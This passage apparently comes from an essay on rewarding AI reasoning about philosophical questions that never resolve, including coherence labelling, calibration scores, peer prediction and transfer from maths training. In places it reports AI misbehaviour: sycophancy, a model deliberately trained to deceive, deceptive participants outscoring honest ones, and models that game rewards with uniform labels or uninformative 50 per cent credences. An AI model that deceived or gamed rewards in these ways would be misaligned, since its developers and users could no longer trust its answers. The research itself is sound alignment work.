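One of the researchers' examples has two rival principles, P and Q, and five judgments, a to e. P implies a, b, c and the denial of d. Q implies c, d, e and the denial of b. P could be causal decision theory, for instance, and b the judgment that one should take both boxes. The agent starts by accepting all five judgments and neither principle. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, it goes through these steps:

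| Step | Theory | Commitments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a theory | Q and a | a, b, c, d, e | 0.970 |
| Revise the commitments | Q and a | Q, not P, a, not b, c, d, e | 0.987 |
| Simplify the theory | Q | unchanged | 0.991 |
| Revise the commitments | Q | Q, not P, not b, c, d, e | 0.992 |

The agent gives up b because Q contradicts it. It then stops using a as a principle, since a theory with one principle is simpler. Finally, it gives up a altogether because nothing in the theory supports it.

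The procedure often finds the highest-scoring state. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random sets of starting commitments, and 95 per cent of the runs reached that state. When they varied the weights at random instead, 88 per cent did. However, a later study, *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared four versions of the procedure over a wide range of settings and found that the results depended heavily on the weights and the set-up. All four were good at removing contradictions, but it was fairly uncommon for an agent to reach a highest-scoring state in which the theory implied all of the agent's commitments and nothing else.

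### Whether different starting points converge

In the example with P and Q, the first step was a tie between P together with e and Q together with a, which the program broke at random. If it had chosen P, the agent would have ended up accepting b and rejecting d, also with a score of 0.992. Two agents that start with the same beliefs and follow the same rules can therefore end up supporting rival theories. The outcome also depends on the starting judgments. If the agent had begun by rejecting d instead of accepting it, there would have been no tie, and it would have settled on P.

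Baumgaertner and Lassiter studied convergence using simulated agents that consider one case at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as whether a thief's attempt to steal a diamond failed. An agent starts with a rule for classifying cases. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent revises one of them, postpones the case or becomes more tolerant of exceptions. Every agent was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but the agents tended to diverge from one another. Limiting this divergence required extensive support, such as shared intuitions, the same starting rule and similar ways of handling conflicts, and even then agents could reach different equilibria.

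Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose assumptions that favour agreement, so they expect real people who reflect alone to converge even less than their agents did. The agents did not talk to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that conversation accounts for much of the agreement in real communities. The agents also sorted abstract strings, and real philosophical questions may restrict the possible answers more.

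The results still count against treating a coherent set of views as an answer to a conceptual question. But convergence is more informative if it is rare, which is a reason to start separate ladders of graders from opposing views.

### Labels that predict one another

Gregor Betz, who helped build the formal model, had already applied the idea to language models with Kyle Richardson in 2022. They trained models on texts by simulated authors, each of whom had consistent beliefs. The models still contradicted themselves, because they learned how often the authors asserted each sentence. Suppose one of three authors believes both X and Y, another only X and the third only Y. Two assert X and two assert Y, but only one asserts both. A model that followed the majority on each sentence would accept X and Y separately but deny that both are true. Betz and Richardson reduced such contradictions with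 a self-training procedure inspired by reflective equilibrium. Models that learn from the whole literature on Newcomb's problem face the same difficulty, since philosophers with incompatible views wrote it.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used coherence to produce training labels without any human judgments. The task is to label each of a set of claims true or false, and the score for a set of labels is

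α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Mutual predictability is the sum, over all the claims, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a claim's label after seeing all the other labels. The search works as follows:

1. Give about eight claims random labels.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the existing ones.
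3. If the new label contradicts an old one, choose the consistent pair of labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

Suppose the search must label four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. A model that sees honesty labelled as more harmless will predict the same label for correct code. Labels that follow a single concept therefore score well, and the search can find them without anyone defining "harmless".

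The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels. The table shows accuracy on new examples.

| Task | Trained on correct labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on coherent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

People were right only about 60 per cent of the time on the last task, so the method brought out a skill that human labels would have hidden. Coherent labels gave 68.0 per cent accuracy at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, compared with 65.5 per cent for crowdworkers' labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model that had learned from 5,000 comparisons with coherent labels. On average this assistant matched one trained with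 the company's own human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

The method can find only concepts that stand out to the model. The researchers showed this by inventing a private preference for poems that mention the sun. When the model had to choose the better of two poems, it did no better than chance. Predictability alone can also be maximised trivially by giving every claim the same label. On the helpfulness task, the search almost always did this unless the researchers also penalised contradictions.

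*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested a substitute for this search that takes less compute, along with several related methods. When a prompt mentioned that some character agreed with one of two maths solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

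Their most relevant test for philosophy mixed maths solutions with claims about what governments ought to do. A good method would be confident about the maths and undecided about the politics. The methods that didn't use correct labels were about equally confident in both. The mixture was artificial, and the models were versions of Llama 3.1 answering without written reasoning, so current models may do better.

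If a developer used coherent labelling to judge which of two essays reasons better, the labels would follow whatever the model already associates with good philosophical essays. That might be sound argument, but it might also be length, confidence or familiar vocabulary. Any of these can produce labels that predict one another well.

### Coherent mistakes

An old objection to coherence as a standard is that a false set of beliefs can be perfectly coherent. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) reply that a language model's pretraining constrains which answers count as coherent. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the model, so each answer has to be likely given the others. Conspiracy theories should score poorly because they conflict with most of what the model has learned. They connect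 this search for coherence with reflective equilibrium, and show that it amounts to preferring the set of answers that takes the fewest bits to describe.

In their example, 35 per cent of people put mustard on burgers and 35 per cent dip their fries in ketchup, but only 17.5 per cent do both. Another 30 per cent use mayonnaise for everything. Mayonnaise for both is the most common combination, even though it is not the most common choice for either food, so it is a more coherent pair of answers than mustard and ketchup.

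Qiu and colleagues offer some evidence that this kind of coherence tracks truth. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and for convincing but incorrect ones, and had a model with only 0.6 billion parameters judge both. Judging each solution separately, this model gave higher probabilities to the deceptive ones. When the score instead measured how much each solution gained from appearing alongside solutions to about five related problems, the honest ones did better. Errors that look plausible alone seem to fit badly with correct work on related problems, though this test covered only deliberate errors.

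A model can learn enough from pretraining to rule out a conspiracy theory, but not causal or evidential decision theory, because rival positions in philosophy each fit well with related views. A model that reads an author's defence of two-boxing can predict that the author will probably defect against a copy, and it can predict a one-boxer's views just as easily. Since both sets of views are coherent, the search would choose the one that the model finds more probable, which depends partly on how many people have written in its favour.

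Qiu and colleagues concede that their guarantee weakens without limit as the questions move away from anything the model has had correct examples of. They also leave open whether the pretrained model's knowledge is enough to pick out a single best equilibrium.

Pushing a model too hard for coherence can make its answers worse. When Qiu and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter model repeatedly revise its answers to school maths problems in light of its other answers, accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent over 40 rounds. But individual runs peaked about halfway through, at an average of 45.9 per cent, and a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop. In some runs, the text also became unnatural to human readers but still scored well on automated benchmarks.

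Defenders of reflective equilibrium have other replies. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, argue that the method requires more than agreement between commitments and principles, so coherent nonsense need not qualify. Beisbart and colleagues reply that whether the method merely preserves people's starting prejudices depends on the weight given to faithfulness, which a critic can inspect and dispute. People could filter their starting judgments, for example by discarding hasty ones, but *Reflective equilibrium is enough* defends the method without a strong filter. These replies make the method easier to defend as a way for a person to think, but a developer still has to choose the weights, and no experiment can show that 0.10 is the right value for faithfulness.

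The formal model does discourage an agent from achieving consistency by holding few views. An agent that abandoned all five judgments and adopted no theory would score only 0.40 in the example with P and Q, because an empty theory gets nothing for systematicity. The penalty for unaccepted implications also discourages an agent from holding a principle while staying silent about what follows from it. A reward that only counted contradictions would lack both protections. A developer could add a simpler protection by requiring the AI system to answer a fixed list of questions and giving no credit for evasive answers, though that would push the system to take sides where it should be unsure.

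Carlsmith proposes experimenting with reflection before basing rewards on it. Developers would let models reflect on their own ethical and philosophical frameworks, perhaps modifying themselves in a safely contained setting, and study where they end up. The three credences could serve as a small first trial. Researchers could give them to many copies of a model, record which credence each copy changed, and have experts rate the copies' reasons without seeing their final credences. If nearly all the copies made the same repair but gave reasons the experts found weak, a reward for coherence would reinforce a habit.

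## Rewarding calibrated uncertainty on questions that never resolve

A model's credences, its degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, can be perfectly consistent with one another and still be far too confident. A good forecaster's credences are also calibrated, which means that, for example, about 70 per cent of the claims rated at 0.7 turn out to be true. A developer might want the same skill in philosophy, because an essay that presents two-boxing in Newcomb's problem as certain misleads its readers even if its arguments are good. But no event will ever show whether one-boxing or two-boxing is rational.

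### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

To train calibration, developers use a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is best when forecasters report the probability they actually believe. The most common is the Brier score, (o − q)², where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if false. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes.

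Suppose a forecaster believes that a claim has probability p but reports q. The score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the report, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so any dishonest report raises the expected penalty. With p = 0.7, for example, the forecaster expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70 per cent and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Many reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If the penalty were simply the distance between o and q, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so training would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

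The proof needs only the forecaster's belief, but computing a score requires o, and nobody can supply o for the claim that a rational person takes both boxes. Averaging over thousands of philosophical questions doesn't help, because o is missing from all of them. If the developer uses a grader's opinion as o, the formula still rewards honest probabilities, but only about what the grader will say.

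### Training where outcomes exist

Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable questions gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q along with each answer and rewarded it with

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model says so honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating exactly how likely that is. With the Brier term alone, it could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

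Researchers trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on mathematics. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the multi-paragraph questions. The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Model | Reading: same task | Reading: six other tests | Maths: same subject | Maths: five other tests |
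|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Rewarded for calibration too | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Accuracy on the reading task was only slightly lower with the calibration reward than with ordinary training (62.1 per cent compared with 63.0 per cent). Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

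Calibration did carry over to other subjects, where the error was about half that of the model trained only on correctness. But an average gap of 21 or 25 points is still large. Damani and colleagues also found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. The other subjects, such as trivia, science and common sense, all had answer keys. Nobody could run the same comparison on arguments about free will, because measuring calibration error also requires outcomes.

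Forecasting is a closer parallel, because forecasters weigh incomplete evidence and the answer arrives later. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), earlier experiments that used outcomes as rewards improved Brier scores by 5 to 10 per cent. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training agents on live events for eight consecutive days and testing each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day.

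These experiments also revealed two problems. The first is that, with enough passes over the same questions, predictions drift towards 0 and 100 per cent, probably because the model is no longer weighing evidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) similarly warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome. The second is that the model can become too reluctant to commit to an answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that rewarding the Brier score alone improved accuracy less than also rewarding correct answers. With the combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4 per cent of the time and made low-confidence guesses on hard questions. A model that never commits to an answer is not much use in philosophy either, so a reward for calibration probably needs to be combined with one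 for committing to an answer.

### Odds that a trader could exploit

One substitute for an outcome is to look for probabilities that would lose money whatever happened. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60 per cent chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it a one-dollar bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most one dollar. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure incoherence by the profit that such a trader could guarantee. For a claim with probability a and its negation with probability b, their measure is

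−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)),

which is zero when a and b add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 are also ten points away from adding up to 1, but give about 0.06, because mistakes near certainty are more expensive.

The researchers applied ten checks of this kind to forecasts by eight models from 2024, then compared the results with the models' Brier scores. The check on conditional probabilities was the most informative. It requires the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, to equal the probability of both P and Q. Incoherence on this check correlated at 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from forecasting websites and at 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the simple check on negations, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

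Using these checks as a reward assumes that making a model more coherent improves its judgment. The correlation might exist only because stronger models are better at both, and the researchers' next experiment suggests this. They built a program that adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove the trader's profit. The forecasts became more coherent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

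A model that answers 50 per cent to everything passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. But a model with no knowledge of the subject could pass all ten by giving every basic claim an independent 50 per cent probability and calculating the probabilities of combinations from those.

### Beliefs that move in a predictable direction

Another rule is that a model's present credence should equal the average credence it expects to have later. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in two-boxing and is about to think through an objection. If there is an even chance that the objection will prove weak and raise its credence to 0.8, then the other possibility should lower it to 0.4, so that the average stays at 0.6. If the model expects to end up at 0.7 on average, its credence should already be 0.7. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property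 a martingale.

Zhonghao He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used the rule to test for entrenchment, the tendency to reason towards what one already believes. A judge model read each step of a model's reasoning and estimated the credence it expressed. The researchers then fitted the equation

change in credence = M × starting credence + constant + noise.

M should be zero for an ideal reasoner. If M is 0.1, a model that starts at 0.9 moves 0.08 further up at each step than one that starts at 0.1.

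The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three system prompts. M was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on whether a conference should accept a paper, and 0.103 on opinions from a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. Entrenchment was therefore worst on the questions most like philosophy. Telling models to think critically made little difference overall. All three exceptions came from the paper reviews when the prompt told the models to stick to their initial view, which should have raised M, so either the prompt or the measurement did not work quite as intended.

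On forecasting questions, set-ups in which M was further from zero had worse Brier scores, which suggests that the test detects something real. The paper reviews showed no such relationship, perhaps because conference decisions are noisy. The researchers suggest turning the test into a training objective but have not tried it, and they did not systematically study models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

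A model rewarded for following the rule could easily do so without reasoning well. A model that never changes its mind has an M of zero, and so does one that changes its mind at random. A positive M can be a good sign if the model's first answers were not confident enough. There is also a theoretical difficulty, because the rule describes someone who learns new facts, whereas a philosopher thinking about Newcomb's problem is mostly working out what follows from things they already accept. The standard theory assumes that a rational person has already worked all of this out.

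### Panels and surveys as stand-ins

A developer could also create an outcome. Ten philosophers might study an argument for a week and then vote on whether it succeeds, while the model predicts the result. The vote supplies o, so the Brier score works as it does for elections. This is a form of imitation, and it assumes that a panel's considered verdict is usually right. If the model found an error that the panel was going to miss, it would score best by confidently predicting the panel's mistake.

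Surveys are a cheap source of training targets. To match the PhilPapers survey, a developer could reward a credence of 0.56 in two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. But the share of philosophers who favour a view doesn't measure how confident they are in it. If every philosopher had a credence of 0.51 in two-boxing, the share would be 100 per cent. If 56 per cent were certain of two-boxing and the rest were certain of one-boxing, the share would be 56 per cent. This reward would also penalise a model for moving away from 0.56 after finding a decisive new argument, at least until a new survey reflected that argument.

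### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction is a family of methods that score people's answers by comparing them with other people's, so that honesty pays even when nobody can check the answers. In the best-known version, described by Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how many respondents will give each answer. An answer earns

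log(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. Answers that are more common than people expected earn a positive score, whether or not most people gave them. Respondents also lose points if their own predictions are inaccurate.

Suppose 40 per cent of respondents would take one box in Newcomb's problem and everyone had predicted 30 per cent.

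| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 40% | 30% | log(0.4 / 0.3) = +0.29 |
| Both boxes | 60% | 70% | log(0.6 / 0.7) = −0.15 |

Each respondent also loses 0.02 for the inaccurate prediction. One-boxers come out ahead although they are the minority.

The scheme encourages honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about other people's. A one-boxer's own view is evidence that others find one-boxing convincing, so a one-boxer should expect more one-boxers than a two-boxer would. The average prediction includes the two-boxers' lower estimates, so the one-boxer should expect one-boxing to turn out more common than predicted. The same reasoning applies to two-boxers. As long as everyone else is honest, each side expects to earn the most by giving its real answer. The proof assumes a large group whose members start with the same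 beliefs about how opinion might be divided and differ only in their own reactions to the question.

It also assumes that no respondent already knows how opinion is divided. If all the respondents had read the PhilPapers results and the division had not changed, they would predict it correctly, and every answer would earn log 1, which is zero.

According to MIT's *Bayesian truth serum*, researchers have applied the truth serum to subjects such as chess, medical diagnoses and artistic judgments. But the serum rewards people for saying what they think and doesn't test whether they are right. Prelec and colleagues later proposed a related method that aims at the truth by choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. It works well for a question such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people think it is, but those who know that the capital is Harrisburg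 also know how common the mistake is, so the correct answer is more popular than predicted. In Newcomb's problem, though, both sides know the other side's argument and consider it a common mistake, so neither has the advantage of the people who know about Harrisburg.

### Copies of one model as respondents

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum as a reward. For each true-or-false question, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction, which served as the respondents. The prompt also contained a user's opinion. When the user stated an opinion, the model changed its answer 23 per cent of the time before training and 4 per cent afterwards. Its accuracy on prompts with an opinion rose from 80 to 93 per cent. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.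 They trained each version once and tested it on 100 questions.

This method is a promising way to make a model state its own view of Newcomb's problem instead of the user's. In Carlsmith's terms, it changes the model's disposition. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that it targets the model's belief, not the correct answer. They also prove that a group that always gave the opposite of its real answer would earn as much as an honest one, though they expect training to avoid this because the model starts out mostly honest. If all 64 responses agree and predict full agreement, the reward is zero and the model learns nothing. Two of their training runs ended up in that state.

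The serum requires each respondent to bring some separate information. The researchers argue that 64 responses from a model qualify because each is an independent draw from what the model believes. These draws are enough to find out the model's opinion, but that is only one opinion about the question. Copies of a model have had exactly the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, unlike philosophers who have read different books and had different teachers.

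A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of n respondents have an average correlation of r, their average is about as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent respondents. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judge models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different small models on rough numerical estimates, so 30 answers are worth 1.65. Thirty answers from a single model can be worth as little as 1.08.

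Using different models helps somewhat. On mathematics problems, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement among different models was a better guide to the right solution than agreement among one model's answers. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among models from the same developer and among more accurate models, so the problem may get worse as models improve. On conceptual questions, a developer can't estimate r, because that requires knowing which answers are wrong.

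Another form of peer prediction works on written answers and uses a small model as the scorer. In the version by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, answer A earns

log P(B given A) − log P(B),

where P is the probability that the scorer assigns to another participant's answer B. The assumption is that honest, informative answers make other answers easier to predict. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then trained it with these scores. It recovered most of its lost accuracy even though the scorer had only 135 million parameters.

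The method seems to work badly in the subjects closest to philosophy. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu, Carroll and Allen suspect that participants' background assumptions differ more outside the sciences. In one experiment, deceptive participants earned more than honest ones whenever they made up at least half the group. Models that sincerely made the same mistake could benefit in the same way, since an essay that overrates the dominance argument would help the scorer predict other essays that overrate it.

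### Whether calibration is the right aim

A model that assigns every philosophical claim a credence of 0.5 looks modest but gives its users no information. No outcome will penalise it, and neither will several of the substitutes for outcomes. A developer can catch some of this behaviour by mixing in questions with known answers, as Canavan and colleagues did. For example, if the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right only half the time, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend two-boxing, so a credence of 0.5 in two-boxing is a mistake. A good model should be nearly certain of two-boxing in that case and less certain when the predictor is right 99 times in 100.

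Automatic modesty can also lead to bad decisions. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that people who don't know which moral theory is right should, where possible, treat this like uncertainty about facts, weighting each theory's evaluation of an act by their credence in the theory. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick similarly suggested giving some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning in Newcomb's problem.

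Suppose someone facing Newcomb's problem has a credence of 0.56 in causal decision theory and 0.44 in evidential decision theory, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Causal theory favours taking two boxes by $1,000, and evidential theory favours taking one by $979,000. Weighted by credence, these advantages are $560 and about $431,000, so one box wins easily. It would still win if the credence in evidential theory were only 0.2 per cent, but two boxes would win at 0.05 per cent. A model that gave every theory a credence of 50 per cent by default would therefore tend to follow whichever theory assigned the highest stakes. Credences may also need to be very precise, since no panel or survey could distinguish 0.05 from 0.2 per cent.

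This approach is controversial. It assumes that a dollar of causal value is comparable to a dollar of evidential value, and the equivalent assumption for moral theories is much harder to defend. Some philosophers, such as Brian Weatherson, deny that people's uncertainty about morality changes what they ought to do.

Some philosophers would also say that there is nothing to be uncertain about. Perhaps "rational" has two meanings, one causal and one evidential, and each gives a different answer to Newcomb's problem. Perhaps moral claims express attitudes rather than describe facts. A credence of 0.6 in a claim with no truth value seems meaningless.

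A model can be unsure whether a question has a correct answer at all. It could give a credence of 0.3 to there being none and divide the remaining 0.7 among the possible answers. Simon Blackburn's work on moral judgments, which he holds express attitudes, suggests another approach. He explains doubt about a moral judgment as the suspicion that one's attitude would change if one's outlook improved. On this account, a credence is a prediction about one's own reflection, so developers could check it roughly by having a model state its credence, reflect at length and state it again. The result would apply only to that model, since another might reach a different view.

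Surveys measure opinion, not truth, but opinion can still be evidence. Philosophers' mistakes are at least partly independent, so a split among well-informed people is a reason not to be certain. A developer could use such a split to choose questions for a model rather than as a training target. If a model had a credence of 0.99 in two-boxing, the developer could ask it which argument the one-boxers had overlooked, and have experts rate the reply.

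## Transfer from mathematics, logic and other checkable subjects

A developer could train a model with verifiable rewards on subjects such as mathematics, logic and forecasting, without scoring its answers to conceptual questions. The transfer hypothesis is that this training will also make the model better at reasoning about free will or decision theory. Because the developer would not reward the model for impressing philosophers, their opinion of its essays would remain useful evidence of how well it reasons.

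Three things might carry over from training on checkable subjects to philosophical questions. The model could pick up general habits of reasoning, such as checking each step and trying another approach when the first fails. It could pick up specific logical skills, such as finding counterexamples. Or it could become better calibrated and more honest about what it doesn't know. A model might gain one of these without the others. For example, it could become very good at finding counterexamples and still present two-boxing in Newcomb's problem as certain.

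### Reasons to expect transfer

One argument for transfer is that something like it happened in human evolution, which favoured a broad ability to reason and produced philosophical ability as a by-product. Bentham's Bulldog points out that nobody's ancestors had more children because they answered Newcomb's problem correctly. Yet people now seem to know some things they cannot verify, such as that stars still exist after they move beyond the edge of the observable universe. If AI developers select for general reasoning, they might get philosophical competence as a by-product too.

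The star example is weaker than it looks because people's confidence in it comes from well-tested physics. The analogy also assumes that humans have a good deal of philosophical knowledge, which is part of the dispute. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that better reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more coherent, so a system with the wrong starting points would stay wrong, and thinks it could go either way.

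The hypothesis is easier to defend for questions that have a factual answer nobody can check in time, such as whether a planned AI system would do something its users later regret. Researchers can build small versions of these questions with known answers and select models that do well on them, but they can't do this for the question of what makes an act wrong.

Carl Shulman, who writes about advanced AI, has proposed a more deliberate use of checkable subjects. Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan and calls it arguably the most promising one:

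1. Train several superintelligent systems, each with a different "epistemic constitution", which is a set of rules for forming beliefs.
2. Compare their answers to checkable questions in mathematics, the physical sciences, forecasting and other subjects.
3. Ask the most successful systems the questions nobody can check, and trust their answers.

The constitutions might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, whether they favor intuitions about particular cases or about general principles, and how they balance simplicity against fit with the data. Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of several leading systems, so that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one constitution.

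The benefit depends on how closely success on checkable questions is related to success on conceptual ones. Suppose a developer tries 20 constitutions, and skill at each kind of question is normally distributed, with correlation ρ between them. The constitution that does best on checkable questions will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on those questions and 1.87ρ above the mean on conceptual ones. The gain on conceptual questions is therefore 0.93 standard deviations if ρ is 0.5, but only 0.19 if ρ is 0.1. Nobody has measured ρ, and measuring it directly would require knowing the answers to conceptual questions.

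A partial solution is to add conceptual questions that philosophers once debated and now consider settled. For example, cases such as reading the correct time from a stopped clock convinced most philosophers that a true belief held for good reasons is not always knowledge. A constitution would get some credit for leading a system to the same conclusion.

This is difficult because a model that has read the literature can repeat the verdict. The developer would need a model trained only on older texts, or new cases that test the same point. Settled questions may also be the easy ones, and someone has to decide which ones count as settled. Testing on them doesn't replace examining the constitutions themselves. If a rule for forming beliefs seems unreasonable on reflection, a good test score is only one consideration in its favour.

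### Reasons to doubt it

Shulman expects cheap AI labour to strengthen the processes that let science correct itself, such as cross-examination and test sets, and to extend them to philosophy. Wei Dai has told him that people understand how science makes progress much better than how philosophy does. The two fields' methods look different, at least on the surface, so Dai would be surprised if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both.

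Dai also observes that cryptographers have to be intelligent and careful, yet most are not particularly good philosophers. Dai suspects that philosophy requires good philosophical intuitions as well, but has little idea what these consist of. The comparison is not decisive for language models, because they have read a great deal of philosophy, while few cryptographers have spent years practising it.

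Selecting a constitution by its results in science could even favor one that handles ethics badly. Everyday intuitions about physics are often mistaken, so the most successful systems might be those that give intuitions little weight, but in ethics, intuitions about cases may be most of the evidence. Constitutions that differ only in how they treat moral intuitions might also get identical scores in mathematics, in which case the scores would give no reason to choose between them.

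Newcomb's problem shows how a checkable test can accidentally settle a model's answer to a conceptual question. If a developer simulates the problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time and rewards the model with the money it wins, training will produce a one-boxer, because one-boxing earns far more on average. This will happen whether or not causal decision theorists are right that the problem rewards irrationality. Training only on mathematics and logic favors neither theory. The model may get better at calculating expected values and at noticing that the answer changes when the predictor is right only half the time, but its choice between causal and evidential decision theory will still depend mostly on what it learned elsewhere.

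### What mathematics training does to other skills

Most experiments on transfer measure performance in other subjects that have answer keys. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics. The first trains the model to reproduce a stronger model's correct solutions, and the second uses reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a difficult science test from 42.6 to 57.7 per cent and on a programming test from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent.

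The two methods differed most on four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. The average score on these tests was 45.7 per cent before training, 53.2 per cent after reinforcement learning and 21.1 per cent after fine-tuning on long solutions. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models and found that many of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved elsewhere. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserves a better balance of skills than fine-tuning does, but brings limited gains outside mathematics.

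In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a follow-up on the same mathematics data, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model and a Gemma model the same reinforcement learning. Both improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. This suggests that the effect depends on the base model, so a result from one is weak evidence about another.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies the Qwen model used before and after training. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions and had a language model identify the main approach in each answer. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, about 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used an approach that was absent from the original model's 16 answers, so training didn't simply remove approaches.

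They explain these changes with a simplified theory in which a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. In an idealised limit, reinforcement learning keeps the strategies that the training problems support most, in their original proportions, and drops the others. If π₀ gives the original probabilities, S is the set of strategies that training favours and M is the set that would work on a new question, the chance of choosing a strategy that works becomes

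π₀(S and M) / π₀(S).

Suppose a model starts on a philosophical question by looking for a counterexample with probability 0.3, deriving consequences from definitions with probability 0.4, comparing similar cases with probability 0.2 and checking whether a word has two meanings with probability 0.1. If only counterexamples and comparisons would help, its chance of starting well is 0.5. If mathematics training left only counterexamples and derivations, in their original proportions, the chance would fall to 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. If only comparing cases would help, the chance would fall from 0.2 to zero. The theory predicts no change on questions that have nothing in common with the training problems. Real training stops well short of this limit, but the example shows how strengthening a skill that is useful in both subjects can make a model less likely to use one that only philosophy needs.

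The narrowing would matter most to someone looking for original arguments. On mathematics problems, training often made a single attempt more likely to succeed but reduced the share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task the Qwen model rarely solved before training, both figures rose. The same training might therefore help a developer who wants one reliable essay on free will but harm one who plans to generate a thousand and keep the most original.

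### From mathematics to open-ended conversation

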